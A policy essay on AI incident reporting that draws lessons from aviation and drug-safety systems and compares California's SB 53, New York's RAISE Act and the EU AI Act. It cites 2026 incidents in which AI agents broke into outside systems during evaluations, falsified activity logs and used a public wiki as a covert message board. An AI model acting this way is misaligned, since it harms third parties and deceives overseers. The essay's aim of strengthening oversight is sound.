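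Airlines must immediately report accidents to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence and publishes its findings. The board can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft, and courts can't use its reports as evidence in lawsuits over damages. Because it doesn't regulate aviation, it has less reason to protect the regulator's reputation. After the 737 MAX crashes, it criticised assumptions about pilots that the FAA had accepted.

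Frontier AI has no such board. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI let them. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how effectively the company had responded, which an accident investigator would regard as central questions.

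Confidential reporting like that for pilots would be easy to set up for AI engineers, who could then tell a body outside their company about a flaw in a test network without risking their careers. Extending the same immunity to the companies that develop AI would be a mistake. The immunity lets pilots keep their licences after admitting a slip, but a company could use it to escape the consequences of skipping safeguards that would have cost it months of sales.

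### Missing and late reports

Most harm from drugs never reaches a regulator. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had estimated what share of reactions went unreported. The median was 94%, so 60 reports would represent about 1,000 cases. That conversion is very rough, because the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, which would put the number of cases anywhere from about 330 to 3,000.

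Doctors left most reactions unreported, even serious or severe ones. In the general practice studies that separated these out, a median of 80% went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In the comparable hospital studies, the median for serious or severe reactions was still 95%.

Reporting may be worse for devices than for drugs. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Medical Device Reporting and Investigation* cites an estimate that as few as 0.5% of device errors were reported to the FDA in 1996. That figure is old and covers errors of all kinds, so it isn't directly comparable with the drug studies.

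The 2025 study looked at manufacturers, who have a legal duty and a deadline. Its researchers compared the date each manufacturer learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report:

| When the report arrived | Number of reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
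| Timing unclear | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 16% of the reports with clear timing were late, and two thirds of those were more than five months overdue. The late reports included 1,004 deaths. These figures leave out any delay before the manufacturer heard about the event.

BMJ Group adds that three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. This may be partly due to the manufacturers' size, since a company that sells millions of glucose monitors will file many reports of every kind. But it also means a regulator could fix much of the problem by inspecting a few companies.

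Companies can profit from delaying reports of harm. In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines because foam inside them could break down and get into users' airways. ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* reported in 2023 that the company had kept selling the machines while withholding more than 3,700 complaints about the foam from the FDA over 11 years.

Reports that do arrive can be misleading or incomplete. MedTech Dive notes that companies often file deaths as injuries or malfunctions, so a search for deaths alone would miss them. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 reports on AI-enabled devices and found substantial gaps in several important fields.

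A regulator can estimate how many incidents it is missing by comparing two lists. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year, outside researchers independently find 10, and 4 are on both lists. The developers then reported 40% of the incidents the researchers found. If they also reported 40% of all incidents, there were about 50 in total. The true number is probably higher, because the most conspicuous incidents are the most likely to be on both lists.

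### Finding a signal

The regulator needs to find patterns in the reports it receives. One simple method drug regulators use is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of reports about one product that mention a given harm with the share for other products.

Suppose an AI regulator has 1,000 reports about Larch, and 30 of them say that Larch gave someone a dangerous dose of a medicine. It also has 10,000 reports about all other models, of which 50 concern the same harm. The ratio is

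(30 / 1,000) / (50 / 10,000) = 3% / 0.5% = 6.

Dangerous doses make up six times as large a share of the reports about Larch as of the other reports. Larch accounts for one report in eleven, so it would have about seven of the 80 cases if the harm were equally common in both sets. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 3.8 to 9.4, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Larch easily meets a common rule of thumb for when to investigate, which requires at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a standard statistical test that suggests more than chance.

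This calculation still works if under-reporting is uniform. If only 6% of every kind of harm gets reported for every model, all four numbers shrink by the same proportion and the ratio stays at 6. The ratio becomes unreliable when people report some harms or some models more readily than others. If 20 of the 30 reports arrived in the week after a newspaper story about Larch and medicines, removing them leaves 10 out of 980, and the ratio falls to about 2.

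The ratio can also rise because a product improves. Suppose Larch originally had 2,000 reports, including the same 30 about medicines, for a ratio of 3. If its developer fixed a billing fault that caused 1,000 of the other reports, the ratio would rise to 6, with no change in the number of people given a dangerous dose.

Most importantly, the ratio doesn't account for how many people use each model. If Larch has a billion users and all the other models together have 500 million, Larch has 30 reports per billion users and the others have 100. Larch may then be the safer product despite its alarming ratio. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Medical Device Reporting and Investigation* similarly warns that the many reports about dental implants don't show that the implants cause a disproportionate amount of harm.

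*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found these problems in a public database built from media coverage. Its 565 reports about self-driving cars described only 75 incidents, and on average 170 days passed between an incident and its report. The researchers could check the database against official records because California requires companies testing such cars to report their collisions and the miles they drive. There is no comparable public record of chatbot use, so an AI regulator should collect usage figures along with incident reports.

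A signal is a reason to investigate further. Doctors sometimes stop a suspected drug to see whether the symptoms go away. An AI regulator can run a better test by repeating the reported conversation hundreds of times on the same version of Larch and on its rivals. If Larch recommends a dangerous dose in 40 runs out of 500 and the others do so in two, the regulator has good evidence that the fault lies in the model, though it would still need to find out whether anybody took the medicine.

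### The duties in California, New York and Europe

The three main Western regimes differ most in what triggers a report and how soon it is due. The European column combines the legal duty with the deadlines in the voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
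| Trigger | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Largely California's definition | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
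| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority in urgent cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
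| Publicity | Reports are confidential, with a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | A yearly report from the office | No public register |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California's reporting triggers are narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Theft of a dangerous model's weights would therefore create no duty to report until somebody got hurt. The catastrophic-risk trigger doesn't fill this gap, because it covers only disasters that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

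The attack on Hugging Face showed how much the reporting requirement leaves out. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any developer was complying with the law.

Snow's conclusion is open to argument. The Act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. About two weeks after Snow spoke, METR published its finding that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. A strict regulator could have asked OpenAI to explain why the falsification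 didn't count.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). These summaries could warn officials about a dangerous model before it injures anyone, but officials would be relying on the developer's own account.

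New York's deadline is much shorter. The bill its legislature first passed in 2025 was also broader, covering serious failures of a developer's controls that demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's, so it requires faster reports but leaves out the same kinds of incidents.

In Europe, the main dispute is whether the duty to report covers accidents during testing. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters thinks this exemption probably put the attack outside the reporting rules (*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*). Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that developers did have to report it, but might not have to report future incidents.

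The exemption sensibly protects ordinary research, but it makes much less sense once a test has damaged somebody else's computers, because the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model was released. The Act already denies the exemption to testing in real-world conditions, but its drafters were thinking of planned trials, not a model that reaches the real world by accident. The Commission should clarify whether the exemption covers such accidents, so that no other developer has to guess.

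The penalties also differ greatly. California's maximum penalty is less than eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. That would hardly matter to a developer worried about losing a large customer, though the public lawsuit that the attorney general would have to bring might matter more. The European maximum is large enough to matter if the Commission can prove that a developer should have reported.

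### Three incidents in 2026

Incidents involving three developers test these laws. An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and OpenAI gave notice on 10 September. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during evaluations going back to April. Google confirmed in September that it had an incident in May.

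| Incident | Time until notice or disclosure | Filing under these laws |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 84 days | None publicly known |
| Anthropic's earliest intrusion | 91 to 120 days | Anthropic told the Commission before going public; no formal report confirmed |
| Google's incident | 93 to 152 days | None publicly known |

All three gaps are far longer than any deadline in the laws, but that alone doesn't mean the developers reported late, because each gap includes the time a developer took to notice the problem as well as the time it then took to tell anyone. The attack on Hugging Face is a rare case where outsiders know both when the developer noticed and when it told someone. OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents, a delay in discovery that better monitoring would have prevented.

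The right response to the Medicare access depends almost entirely on when OpenAI first noticed it, which can't be determined from the dates of the access and the notice alone. If OpenAI noticed on 7 September, it took 81 days to discover the access and three more to give notice, which would meet even New York's deadline but would call for better monitoring. If it noticed on 20 June, it discovered the access within two days but waited another 82 to give notice, which would call for a large fine.

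SB 53 probably didn't require a report in either case, because unauthorised access to a portal doesn't injure anyone by itself. The European code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, but to apply it, the AI Office would have to decide whether the breach was serious enough, whether the testing exemption applied and whether an Australian victim counted.

The reporting of Anthropic's case is better documented. TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI* reports that Commission officials said on 31 July that both Anthropic and OpenAI had told them about their incidents before telling the public. Anthropic's disclosure came ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If Anthropic found the intrusions only when it reviewed its old tests after OpenAI's finding, nearly all of the delay was due to late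 discovery. That would reflect well on its honesty but badly on its monitoring, since models had been breaking into real companies for up to four months without anyone noticing.

An informal warning also gave the Commission too little information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the AI Office found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient and sent both requests for information. California has no comparable record for Anthropic's intrusions, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover them.

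Google's case is the hardest to judge. The incident happened in May and Google confirmed it in September, so the delay was at least 93 days. A confirmation also differs from a report, because a company can confirm an incident that journalists or researchers have already found. An authority that learns about an incident that way gains nothing from the duty to report.

Two other OpenAI incidents raise the same concern. Between 11 May and 2 July, its agents used a German wiki for software developers as a message board. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Separately, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems incident.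 OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

Outsiders can't even be sure whether OpenAI filed a report on the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that a Commission spokesman confirmed on 7 September that it had, though he wouldn't say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident, and linked to its own article on the same spokesman's remarks. The confirmation probably deserves more weight, because several outlets understood it the same way. A public register listing only the developer, the type of incident and the filing date would have settled the matter without revealing any trade secrets.

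California's Office of Emergency Services could make an even simpler improvement by adding the date of discovery to the state's reporting form. According to Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53, the form must include the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to include the date of discovery, although the 15-day deadline runs from it. The office could also ask for the log entry or message that first alerted the developer, and check a sample of the answers against the developer's records.
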